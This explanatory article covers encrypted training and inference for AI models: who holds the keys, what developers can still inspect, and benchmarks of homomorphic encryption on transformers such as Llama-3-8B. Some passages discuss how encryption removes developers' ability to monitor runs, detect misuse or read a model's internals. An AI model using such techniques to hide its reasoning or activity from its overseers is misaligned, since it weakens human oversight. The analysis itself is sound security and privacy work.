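# Encrypted training and inference as limits on developer inspection of AI models

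## Who can see inside a model, and who holds the key

Encrypted training and encrypted inference keep part of the work of building and running an AI model unreadable to some of the people involved. Inference is the use of a finished model to answer prompts. Most designs aim to hide a customer's data from the company that runs the computers. Some also hide parts of the work from the model's developer, which can normally read all of it. How much a design hides depends on who holds the decryption key and what a court, a government or a thief could force that holder to give up.

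### What there is to read

A language model is a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and they then determine how it behaves. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

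When someone sends a prompt, the computer turns it into a list of numbers, x, and passes the list through many layers. In simplified form, each layer computes h = f(Wx), where W is that layer's table of weights and f is a simple fixed function. The resulting list, h, contains the layer's activations and becomes the input to the next layer. The last layer gives probabilities for the next fragment of text. The computer picks a fragment and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The weights are the same for every user, while the prompt, activations and answer are specific to each use. Hiding activations alone achieves little, because anyone who has the weights and the text of a conversation can recompute the activations, apart from rounding differences.

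Developers inspect a model's weights, activations, prompts and answers for different purposes. Interpretability researchers need the weights and activations to work out how a model arrives at its answers. Engineers tracing a fault want the prompt that triggered it. Staff who look for misuse need prompts and answers, often many together, because some serious risks may show only across several interactions, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). A useful reply to a complaint about an automated decision depends on the record of that run as well as on knowledge of the model.

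### The parties

The developer trains the model and usually owns it, the host runs the machines, and the customer sends the prompts. An auditor examines the system for a regulator, the public or the developer itself. A person affected by a decision may never use the system. If a bank screens loan applications with a model, the bank is the customer, and the applicant sees neither the prompt nor the answer.

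NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes developers who fear that a host's administrators will copy their weights, hosts who fear malicious code in a developer's software, and customers who fear that either one will read or leak their data. These fears are reasonable on ordinary machines, because weights and data sit in memory in readable form.

One firm may fill several roles, and its roles may differ between customers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company sells its Claude models through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. On its own service, Anthropic is both developer and operator. A hospital that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers is both host and customer.

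What an auditor can learn depends on the access the others grant. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, where the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs, from white-box access to the weights, activations and gradients (measures of how a small change in one number would alter the result). They argue that black-box tests can mislead because a system may pass simple statistical checks for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. They also describe an arrangement in which the auditor can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights. This arrangement matters for encryption because it lets the auditor examine a model without possessing it.

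### Model inspection and run inspection

Model inspection means studying a model's weights, or its behaviour on inputs that the inspector chooses. Run inspection means reading the prompt, activations and answer from a single use of the model. A developer can lose the ability to inspect runs and still be able to inspect the model.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. It copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees no logs, prompts or answers, according to AWS's *Data protection*. Anthropic, for example, cannot read what a Bedrock customer asked Claude, though it can still run any experiment on its own copy of the same weights. Developers who publish their weights are in a similar position, because users can run the models on their own hardware, which makes it harder to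 see how they are used, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Inspecting a model does not fully make up for losing access to its conversations. In August and September 2025, three faults degraded Claude's answers even though Anthropic had the weights. The faults were in the software that served the model, so studying the weights would not have found them. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst hour. Another came and went depending on what else the machine had been doing. Engineers needed the failing conversations to reproduce the faults, but Anthropic's privacy controls limited their access, especially to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic put more of the blame on its noisy quality tests, so privacy was only part of the problem.

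A developer that never held the weights in plaintext, meaning readable form, cannot study them. It also cannot get an answer to even a test prompt unless the key holder cooperates.

Company rules can also restrict inspection of runs without encrypting anything against the developer, and rules change. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* described a setting, compulsory for certain models, that let Bedrock share customers' data with developers. By November, the page described that setting as a leftover and said AWS shared nothing with developers. It also said that AWS kept prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and could have its own staff review them, because Anthropic made human review a condition of access. Zero data retention, a provider's promise not to keep prompts and answers after processing a request, is also such a rule. By itself, it does not stop the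 provider's machines from handling the text in readable form.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption turns plaintext into ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone without the key. In *Confidential computing*, a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, Attoresi distinguishes data at rest on a disk, data in transit between machines, and data in use during a computation. Ordinary AI services encrypt data in the first two states. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, for example, lists the standard AES-256 cipher for storage and the TLS protocol for transmission. These protect the data from someone who steals a disk or intercepts traffic, but the service can still read it because it decrypts the data before computing.

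The processor must decrypt a model's weights and inputs before computing on them because ordinary ciphers do not preserve arithmetic. If you encrypt 2 and 3 with AES, add the two ciphertexts, and decrypt the sum, you get gibberish instead of 5. A layer that computes Wx therefore needs the unencrypted W and x. Special ciphers allow computation on encrypted data, but in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for AI inference at scale. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private model serving, still calls the overhead of cryptographic methods impractical for large language models.

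Some features only resemble encryption. ChatGPT's locked chats require a four-digit PIN, which helps protect them from someone who picks up the user's phone. Engadget's *ChatGPT now lets you lock sensitive chats behind a PIN* reports that, according to OpenAI, locked chats are not end-to-end encrypted and locking them does not change how long the company keeps the text.

Several techniques can narrow what the service or the developer sees:

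- Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on ciphertexts, so a server can compute on data it cannot read and return a result that only the key holder can decrypt.
- A threshold key is a decryption key split into shares, so that only a quorum, say three holders out of five, can decrypt by acting together. The related technique of secure multi-party computation, which *SoK* (2025) surveys among other privacy technologies for AI, lets parties who distrust one another compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs.
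- An enclave is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the machine's operator is not meant to read. Data is in plaintext there, but only there, and the chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, of which code the enclave is running.
- Obfuscation rewrites a program so that anyone can run it but no one can learn how it works inside.
- A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. It lets the owner of a hidden model answer a question about it without opening it.

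### Who holds the key

A key can encrypt either customers' runs or the model's weights, and what the developer can see differs a good deal between the two. The middle column below is for a developer that has its own readable copy of the weights, and the last column is for one that has a readable copy only if it holds the key.

| Key holder | Key locks prompts and answers: what the developer can read | Key locks the weights: what the developer can read |
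|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every run, and the model's behaviour on any other input | Everything |
| Customer | Only what the customer passes on about its runs; the model on other inputs | Only the answers or measurements that the customer releases |
| Quorum | A run, if enough share-holders agree to open it; the model on other inputs | The weights or test results, if enough share-holders agree |
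| Chip | What the approved code sends out of the enclave, such as a safety alert; the model on other inputs | What the approved code sends out, such as answers to test prompts |
| No one | Nothing of past runs once the keys are gone; the model on other inputs | Answers from an obfuscated program, but no weights or activations |

Customers are getting control of encryption keys for stored records first. OpenAI is testing a system called Private Safety Processing, in which business data is stored either on the customer's machines or at OpenAI under keys the customer controls. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI receives a narrow safety signal without the underlying text, and contrasts this with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models. Customers may also get such keys for Anthropic's models on Amazon's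 cloud. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentions plans for customer-managed keys in a programme for eligible customers, who have zero retention until December 31, 2026. However, holding the key to stored records does not stop the machine from reading the data while the model is running.

Companies are turning to keys held in the chip. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service in which the enclave generates the keys and never shares them with Cohere, the developer and operator. On November 25, 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot of its own version, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Customers of such services depend on the hardware manufacturer, which Attoresi calls the originating source of trust. For models of this size, arrangements in which a quorum or no one holds the key are still mostly limited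 to research.

The rows also differ in how courts and governments can force access. If the developer can read its logs, a single order to the developer can be enough. In The New York Times's copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. If the customer holds the only key, the order has to go to the customer. If a quorum holds it, the order must reach enough members, who may live under different governments. If a chip holds it, there is no keyholder to subpoena, but a government might order the operator to load different code. The protection then depends on whether customers check the attestation and refuse to connect if the code has changed.

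### Reasons for hiding a model's internals

Customer privacy is the most familiar reason to limit what developers can see. People type medical, legal and commercial secrets into these systems, and OpenAI has reportedly hired hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT logs, some of which contain personal information (Ferreira, 2026, *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*). But developers also use this access to catch abuse. Anthropic discovered in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons, and CBS News attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a system the company oversees.

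Developers also want to protect weights from theft, since a stolen copy works as well as the original and the thief can remove its safeguards. The research organisation RAND grades weight security on five levels and recommends the top two for models with dangerous capabilities. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report that places both companies at or just below level 3. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may wish to block even its own direct access to the weights from the start of training. This would stop employees from leaking the weights, because they could not read them.

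The same arrangement could also limit any one party's power over a very capable model. A party with sole control can retrain the model in secret, remove its limits or use it for private ends. If changing or copying the weights required the consent of several institutions, no executive or government could do this alone. But those institutions could also block an urgent repair, and they may collude. Split keys also don't prevent misuse by a party who can already use the model freely through its normal interface.

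A last reason to limit inspection is that, if some AI systems have interests, constantly reading their internal states might wrong them, much as it would wrong a person. Whether any system has interests is unsettled, and developers who could not read those states would lose one way to find out whether the system is safe or suffering.

Where these reasons call for hiding weights from the developer, encrypting them after training may not be enough, because a developer that trained the model in plaintext may have kept a copy. Encrypting the original file doesn't protect that copy, and no one can prove that no copy exists. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly note that insecure backups can leave weights exposed to theft. A smaller concern is that a file encrypted with an older cipher may not stay secure. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had helped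 find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer post-quantum standards. To keep weights from the developer with any confidence, the encryption has to be in place before training begins.

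## Running a model on encrypted inputs

Homomorphic encryption lets a server run a model on a prompt it cannot read. A scheme from 2010 shows how this works, using arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

### Arithmetic on ciphertexts

In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers* (2010), van Dijk, Gentry, Halevi and Vaikuntanathan encrypt one bit at a time. The key is an odd number, p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, you choose a small random number r and another random number q, and compute

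c = m + 2r + pq.

To decrypt, you divide c by p and check whether the remainder is odd or even. In symbols, m = (c mod p) mod 2. The division removes pq, and 2r is even, so whether the remainder is odd or even depends only on m.

With p = 101, you could encrypt 1 as 1 + 2×3 + 101×7 = 714, and 0 as 0 + 2×2 + 101×5 = 509. A server without the key can add these ciphertexts to get 1,223. The key holder divides that by 101 and gets a remainder of 11, which is odd, so the sum decrypts to 1. The server can also multiply the ciphertexts to get 363,426, which leaves a remainder of 28. That is even, so the product decrypts to 0. Both results are correct, since 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 × 0 = 0. Any computation can be built from additions and multiplications of bits, so a scheme that allows both can in principle run any program.

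The remainders 7 and 4 in the two original ciphertexts are their noise. Without noise, every encryption of 0 would be an exact multiple of p, and anyone with a few of them could work out p. But adding ciphertexts adds their noise (7 + 4 = 11), and multiplying them multiplies it (7 × 4 = 28). If the server multiplies the product by 714 again, the noise reaches 196, which is more than p. The remainder is then 196 − 101 = 95, which is odd, so decryption gives 1 instead of the correct answer, 1 × 0 × 1 = 0.

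These toy numbers are not secure, because an attacker could try every possible p instantly. A real key would be more than a thousand binary digits long, and each encrypted bit would be far longer. A larger p also leaves more room for noise, but still allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row. Cryptographers call the longest such chain in a computation its depth, and a neural network with dozens of layers has a large depth.

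Craig Gentry's 2009 solution was bootstrapping. The customer encrypts the key and gives the result to the server. The server then runs the decryption formula as another homomorphic computation, using the encrypted key in place of the real one. This produces a new ciphertext of the same bit, whose noise depends only on the decryption computation and not on the old ciphertext's history. The server sees neither the key nor the bit. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) notes that every system that bootstraps assumes it is safe to publish a key encrypted under itself.

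### CKKS

Running a language model on inputs encrypted bit by bit would be too slow to be practical, so most researchers use CKKS, an encryption scheme that Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017. A CKKS ciphertext holds a list of real numbers, often 32,768 of them, each in its own slot. The server can add or multiply two lists slot by slot in one operation.

In simplified form, a CKKS ciphertext is a pair (a, b), where a is random and b = −a·s + m + e. Here s is the secret key, m is the message and e is a small random error. All arithmetic wraps around at a very large number Q. The key holder computes a·s + b and gets m + e. The integer scheme removes its noise completely at decryption, but in CKKS the error stays in the answer, like a rounding error. Neural networks tolerate such small errors well.

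CKKS stores decimals as large whole numbers. If the scale is 1,000, then 1.5 becomes 1,500 and 2 becomes 2,000. Their product, 3,000,000, has a scale of a million, so the server divides it by 1,000 to get 3,000, which is 3 at the original scale. That division also shrinks Q by a factor of 1,000. Each multiplication therefore uses up part of Q, called a level, and when the levels run out the server must bootstrap. Kanpak and Unat's settings leave 13 usable levels between bootstraps. Each bootstrap takes 368 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip, which is roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication takes.

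### One transformer layer under encryption

Most language models are transformers. The largest transformer that researchers regularly run under encryption is Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights in 32 layers. The customer's computer first splits the prompt into short fragments of text called tokens and turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers. A 128-token prompt gives 524,288 numbers, which fill 16 ciphertexts.

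The arrangement of these numbers in the slots is called packing. It matters because the server cannot pick out a single slot and can only rotate the whole list, moving every number by the same number of places. To multiply a list by a table of weights, the server can multiply the list and its rotations slot by slot with the table's diagonals, then add the results. For example, the table might have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the encrypted list might be (5, 6). The main diagonal is (1, 4), and multiplying it with (5, 6) gives (5, 24). The other diagonal is (2, 3), and multiplying it with the rotated list (6, 5) gives (12, 15). The sum, (17, 39), is the correct product.

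Rotations are slow. In *EncFormer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that a rotation took 2.32 milliseconds on an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, while multiplying a ciphertext by plaintext numbers took 0.36. Much of the progress in this field has come from packings that need fewer rotations. In *MOAI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put one column of the table in each ciphertext, so each ciphertext holds the same feature of every token. Multiplying by plaintext weights then requires only scaling columns and adding them, without rotations. For the matrix products in BERT-base, an older Google model that classifies text, MOAI needs 9,648 rotations. That is 2.3 times fewer than THOR, a 2025 system by Moon and colleagues that many later papers use as a baseline.

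The layer uses its weights to compute three tables, called queries, keys and values. It then multiplies the queries by the keys to score how relevant each token is to every other token. Both of these tables are encrypted, and multiplying two ciphertexts is slower, taking 2.65 milliseconds in Zhu and colleagues' test.

Next comes softmax, which turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It replaces each score x with e^x and divides by the sum. CKKS has neither exponentials nor division, so the server needs substitutes made of additions and multiplications. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, describe a common one for the exponential:

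e^x ≈ (1 + x/128)^128.

The server can approximate e^x by dividing x by 128, adding 1, and squaring the result seven times. For x = −1 this gives 0.3664, while the true value is 0.3679. To divide by an encrypted number a, the server can start with a guess y for 1/a and repeatedly replace y with y(2 − ay). If a is 4 and the first guess is 0.2, the next two values are 0.24 and 0.2496, close to the correct 0.25. Each round uses two more levels of multiplication.

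*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Themis, a system that uses a less demanding method for softmax. Squaring softmax weights and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the weights for scores twice as large. Themis therefore shrinks the scores, approximates the exponential over a short range, and repeats the squaring and rescaling until the weights correspond to the original scores. Most layers need two rounds of this, and the last layer needs five.

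After softmax, the server multiplies the weights by the table of values and sends the result through a feed-forward block of more matrix products and another nonlinear function. Polynomials replace that function and the normalisation steps. The server bootstraps where levels run short, then starts the next layer.

A polynomial is accurate only over the range its designers chose, and language models occasionally produce activations far larger than the rest. Covering these outliers requires longer polynomials, which use more levels. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, reduce the outliers by putting fixed extra tokens before the prompt and by mixing the coordinates of the activations so that no single one dominates. Fan and colleagues measure the usual range on sample text and widen it by a factor of 1.2. Neither method guarantees that activations will stay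 in range for every future prompt. An engineer could log an out-of-range activation on an ordinary server, but under encryption only the customer holding the key could see it, and customers have little reason to check.

### What the server can still read

In Themis and most similar systems, the server holds the weights in plaintext and the customer holds the key. The server cannot read the prompt, the activations or the answer, so a developer who operates the server loses run inspection but keeps model inspection.

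Encryption leaves some details of a run visible. Fan and colleagues treat the length of the prompt, the running time and the model's design as public. They also assume that the server follows the protocol. Encryption alone would not stop a dishonest operator from running a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for.

The customer can also weaken the protection by accident. The server already has a and b, so if someone gives it the exact value of a·s + b, it can solve for the key s. Kanpak and Unat avoid this attack by never returning decrypted results to the server. A customer who wants to report a bad answer should send its text, not the raw decrypted numbers. A court that orders a customer to hand over a transcript should also ask only for text, since the raw numbers could expose other conversations encrypted under the same key.

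A developer that rents machines from a host may want to encrypt the weights as well, in which case the host loses both kinds of inspection. Computing with encrypted weights is slower, because every multiplication by a weight becomes a multiplication of two ciphertexts, which was about seven times slower in Zhu and colleagues' timings. It also takes more memory. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plaintext weights of Llama-3-8B already take up hundreds of gigabytes once a server has converted them to the form CKKS needs. Encrypting them roughly doubles that, since a ciphertext has two parts. Training encrypted weights is harder still, because the host must also compute each adjustment on ciphertexts.

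Encrypted weights also complicate the choice of key holder. Standard CKKS can multiply two ciphertexts only if they share a key, so the weights and the prompts must be encrypted under the same one. A developer who holds that key can decrypt customers' prompts, while a customer who holds it can decrypt the weights. A threshold key, which is split among several parties, avoids both outcomes, but its holders must cooperate to decrypt every answer.

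### Reading a prompt

Encrypted inference began with much smaller models. In 2016 CryptoNets, a system from Microsoft Research, recognised encrypted images of handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. Its network squared its activations instead of using more complicated nonlinear functions. By 2025 a system called Orion could detect objects in encrypted images with a network of 139 million weights, according to NYU's *Encryption breakthrough lays groundwork for privacy-preserving AI models*.

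A language model first reads the whole prompt, processing all its tokens together, and then generates the answer one token at a time. Most encrypted systems have focused on the reading stage. THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT-base on 128 tokens with one A100. In December 2025, *Cerium* (2025), a framework that spreads encrypted computation over several chips, extended encrypted reading to Llama-3-8B. Park and colleagues report that it took 295 seconds to read 128 tokens on eight H100s.

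Themis processes the same number of tokens with Llama-3-8B in 366.4 seconds on a single H100. Fan and colleagues adapted THOR's packing to Llama and ran it on the same chip, where it took 1,651.9 seconds, or 4.51 times as long. Much of the difference comes from preparing the weights. A server has to convert plaintext weights into the form CKKS uses before it can multiply a ciphertext by them, and the THOR-style version converted the same weights repeatedly. Themis reuses the converted copies, which cut this step from 30 seconds to about 1 second in the first layer.

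Accuracy appears to fall only slightly. In an unencrypted test on only 1,016 tokens, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 12.67 to 12.79 when Fan and colleagues replaced the nonlinear functions with polynomials. The paper leaves the encrypted model's perplexity blank. In a separate test on one prompt, three encrypted runs all predicted the expected next token.

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that is about four times faster than Themis on one H100. The system measures how long each operation and each transfer between chips takes, and automatically works out how to divide the job. It reads 128 private tokens in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. The speed-up is only 3.7 times, partly because softmax and normalisation require bootstraps that must run one after another. The final activations differed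 from the unencrypted ones by about 0.035%, which is a good numerical match but does not directly measure the quality of the text. TurboFHE is nearly 12 times faster than *Cerium*'s published time on the same number of H100s, a large gain for less than a year.

Some papers report less computing time per input because their systems process many inputs at once. MOAI averages 2.36 minutes per input for BERT-base on one chip, over a batch of inputs that share ciphertexts. With 128 tokens per input, a full batch holds 256 inputs and would take about ten hours. Batching suits a hospital classifying its own archive overnight. But all the inputs must share a key, so strangers who each want an answer would have to trust one another with their prompts.

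### Generating an answer

Generation repeats much of the work for every token. Ordinary services reduce this work by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so each step processes only the newest token. The cache is hard to use under encryption because it grows at every step, while most packings assume a fixed size. Its entries are also short compared with a ciphertext, which leaves most slots empty.

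Cachemir fills the empty slots with copies of the new token's numbers, arranged so that one multiplication does several parts of the calculation. It also stores the cache in a layout that lets the server add a new token with little computation. On one A100, Llama-3-8B takes 1.61 minutes per token, including a small share of the time spent reading the prompt. Yu and colleagues obtained this figure by timing the parts of a layer and adding them up, for a 64-token prompt and a total length of 512 tokens. Bootstrapping accounts for 59% of the time. The polynomial version of the model scored 71.57% on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, against 71.32% for the original, and its perplexity was unchanged. Speed is a bigger problem than accuracy, because an answer of 100 English words, or about 130 tokens, would take three and a half hours at this rate.

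Cachemir also depends on the customer's computer. At the end of each step, the server has encrypted scores for every possible next token. The customer must decrypt them, choose a token, encrypt it, and send it back. The customer therefore has to stay online throughout and receives the full list of scores, which some developers withhold because it can help a competitor copy the model.

Kanpak and Unat built a system, AR-HE, that keeps the whole text-generation loop on the server. The server computes an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token, then multiplies it by the table of all tokens to fetch the chosen token's numbers. It must process the entire vocabulary each time, because skipping any entry would reveal something about the choice. With GPT-2 small, a 2019 model more than 60 times smaller than Llama-3-8B, reading the prompt takes 4,630 seconds on one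 H100 and each new token takes 544 seconds. Leaving the choice of tokens to the customer would save only 2.2% of the server's time. Bootstrapping contributes much more to the delay. Each token needs 1,072 bootstraps, and You and colleagues report 18.8 milliseconds per bootstrap on the same type of chip, about a twentieth of the time a bootstrap takes in AR-HE. Their settings are different, but better software could probably make AR-HE much faster.

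For comparison, the time ordinary inference takes can be estimated from how long a chip needs to read the model's weights from memory. At two bytes per weight, Llama-3-8B takes up 16 gigabytes, which an H100 can read in about 5 milliseconds and an A100 in about 8. Generating one token requires reading all the weights once, and so does processing a prompt of 128 tokens. The table's slowdowns for Llama-3-8B are based on an assumed 10 milliseconds for either task, so they are rough estimates. The GPT-2 estimate uses Zhu and colleagues' measurement of 4.2 milliseconds for an unencrypted run on an A100.

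| System | Task | Hardware | Encrypted time | Times slower than unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis (Fan and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | One H100 | 366.4 s | About 37,000 |
| TurboFHE (You and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s | About 9,500 |
| TurboFHE (You and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 s | About 2,500, with eight times the hardware |
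| Cachemir (Yu and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B generates one token | One A100 | 97 s | About 10,000 |
| AR-HE (Kanpak and Unat) | GPT-2 small generates one token | One H100 | 544 s | About 130,000 |

These estimates fit with a 2026 survey by Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") puts the gap at roughly four orders of magnitude and calls it the main barrier to practical use. Only 20% of the systems surveyed keep the whole prompt encrypted while running a standard model without changing or retraining it.

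Encrypting only part of the prompt can save a lot of computation. Park and colleagues process 4,096 tokens with Llama-2-7B but encrypt only the last 128. They estimate, from the time for one layer, that eight RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards would take 85 seconds to process the prompt and 33 seconds to generate each new token. A lawyer could send a long public statute in plaintext and encrypt only the client's question. The server's operator could read the statute, which may reveal something about the case.

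The gap could be wider for the largest models. Many of them use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and the activations determine which ones. A server that cannot read the activations cannot skip the unused weights, so it would have to compute with all of them. Enclaves avoid most of this overhead because the chip computes on plaintext.

Small models are already more practical. In August 2026 Google presented HEIR, a tool that converts ordinary trained models into encrypted ones. *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026) describes four examples that run on a single processor thread: models that recommend content, detect credit card fraud, flag unusual network traffic and recognise a spoken trigger word. A bank could use such a fraud detector through an outside company without showing the company any transactions. The company also would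 not see which transactions its model had flagged, so it would depend on the bank to report mistakes.

### Sharing the work between two parties

Bootstrapping and polynomial substitutes take a lot of computation because the server has to do everything alone. If the customer's computer stays connected, the two can divide the work using secret sharing, which splits a number into two parts that each look random. Suppose all sums wrap around at 100. You could split 7 into 62 and 45, which add to 107 and wrap to 7, and split 5 into 81 and 24. One party adds 62 and 81 and gets 43, and the other adds 45 and 24 and gets 69. Those results add to 112, which wraps to 12, so the parties have the correct sum without either having seen the original numbers. They can also multiply, but they have to exchange messages for each round of multiplication.

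EncFormer uses homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and secret sharing for the nonlinear functions. To switch from encryption to shares, the server adds a random number to each encrypted activation and sends the result to the customer, who decrypts it. The customer now has the activation plus the random number, and the server knows the random number, so each holds one share. When the parties encrypt the shares again, the new ciphertexts start with a full set of levels, so EncFormer never needs to bootstrap.

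This requires the two sides to exchange a lot of data. With BERT-base and 128 tokens, they exchange 2.2 gigabytes while computing the nonlinear functions, and about 10% more when they switch between methods. One run takes 2.1 minutes on a fast local network and 8.9 minutes on a slow connection with long delays. The same model takes 4.5 milliseconds without encryption, so even the faster run is about 28,000 times slower. Zhu and colleagues also had to retrain the model for each task. Accuracy fell from 92.43% to 91.78% in judging whether film reviews are positive, and from 72.56% to 70.03% on a harder test of logical inference.

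When Zhu and colleagues compared EncFormer with THOR using the same encryption software, EncFormer was 3.5 times faster on a local network. Since then, You and colleagues have run THOR's version of BERT-base in 24.6 seconds on one A100. That is about a fifth of EncFormer's best time, and it required no communication during the run. Faster software has removed much of the reason to keep the customer connected, at least for a model of this size.

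The French encryption company Zama has the customer do more of the work. According to Zama's *Inference*, the server computes only the linear layers on ciphertexts, and the customer's computer decrypts the results and computes attention and the other nonlinear functions. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the two computers exchange about 18 megabytes per token. The customer can read activations that the server cannot, including the inputs and outputs of each linear layer. With enough of these input-output pairs, a customer could solve for the layer's weights, so the method is better suited to models whose weights are already public.

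## Training a model whose weights no one can read

If a model is trained under encryption, the developer never has a readable copy of the weights. The training server has to compute every weight update on ciphertexts.

Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 2, and multiplies its input by that weight. Given an input of 3, it outputs 6. If the correct output is 9, the loss, a measure of error, is (6 − 9)² = 9. The gradient, which measures how the loss changes with w, is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. A training step moves w slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, to 2 + 0.01 × 18 = 2.18. The model now outputs 6.54, and the loss is about 6.05.

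All of this is addition and multiplication, so a server could do it on encrypted numbers, but its operator would never see that the loss had fallen. Computing the new w also takes several multiplications, and the next step adds more, so the server has to keep refreshing its ciphertexts by bootstrapping throughout training.

### The customer holds the key

In 2017, Andrew Trask published a tutorial that trains a small network with encrypted weights on readable data. The network's predictions are also encrypted, so the key holder decides which of them anyone can read. Trask suggested this as a way for people to keep control of a very capable AI. Because the training data is readable, the method would not hide a hospital's records from the company doing the training.

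*Towards Deep Neural Network Training on Encrypted Data* (Nandakumar, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) describes training a network on encrypted examples and labels. The data owner sends them to a service provider, which trains the network without the key and produces weights that only the data owner can decrypt. The team reported 96% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits, but the networks were tiny. One had 104,938 weights, which the team described as too large for most homomorphic schemes, so they also shrank the images to 8 by 8 pixels and designed a network with only 2,778 weights. They expected fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small dataset, to become feasible sooner than training a complex model from scratch.

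Later work has mostly followed that route. Rho and colleagues fine-tuned a small transformer under encryption in 2025. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that does the same job about eight times faster. The developer runs the server and the customer holds the only key.

Felid leaves the model's original weights unchanged and in plaintext, and trains small matrices whose product it adds to them, a method called LoRA. The fine-tuned model uses W + AB in place of a 768 by 768 weight matrix W, where A is 768 by 2 and B is 2 by 768. A and B together contain 3,072 numbers, compared with 589,824 in W. The server also trains a final block that turns the model's output into a classification. A, B and this block stay encrypted throughout.

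One training step works as follows:

1. The customer's computer turns 16 examples of 128 tokens each into lists of numbers, encrypts them and sends them to the server. They fill 48 ciphertexts with no empty slots.
2. The server runs the model on them. It multiplies the encrypted inputs by the plaintext W, then by the encrypted A and B, and adds the results. This forward pass takes 372 seconds, including the final classification.
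3. The server computes the loss, which it has only as a ciphertext.
4. The server works backwards through the layers to find the gradient for each number it is training. This takes 258 seconds.
5. The server uses the encrypted gradients to update A, B and the final block, which takes 20 seconds.

The whole step takes 650.6 seconds on one NVIDIA H200, and bootstrapping accounts for 60% of that. Felid saves time in two ways. It replaces softmax, which needs division, with a score based on the distance between one token's query and another token's key. The score is close to 1 if they are similar and close to 0 if they are far apart. Felid also applies some of the nonlinear functions during bootstrapping, so they add almost no time. A batch needs 919 bootstraps, compared with 2,300 for Rho and colleagues' older method, which took 5,238 seconds when Zhang and colleagues reran it in their own software.

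RTE, a small dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, has about 2,490 training examples, or 156 batches. Five passes over the data take 780 steps, which is 5.9 days with encryption. Without encryption, a chip like this should need only seconds. The encrypted model then gets 60% of the test questions right, when guessing would get about half. The original model scored 59% after ordinary fine-tuning, so encryption does not explain the poor score. The model has only two layers, and a model that small is bad at this task.

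Better software could shorten the wait. Each bootstrap takes 398 to 476 milliseconds in Felid's software, while Rho and colleagues' proprietary library takes 60 to 137 on a consumer graphics card. But even if bootstrapping took no time, the job would take more than two days. Larger datasets take longer. According to Zhang and colleagues, Rho and colleagues' system needed between 82 and 202 hours on eight graphics cards for each of three bigger tasks, and two of those runs made only one pass over the data.

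Pretraining, the initial training of a model, is far from feasible for the largest models. Felid processes about three tokens a second, so a trillion tokens would take one H200 about 10,000 years, and large models train on many trillions. The largest models also have at least 10,000 times as many weights as Felid's two layers, which contain about 14 million, and the work per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Pretraining would also have to change every weight, so W itself would be encrypted. In Zhang and colleagues' timings, multiplying by an encrypted table of this size took 18.5 times as long as by a plaintext one, and the gap widened as the tables grew.

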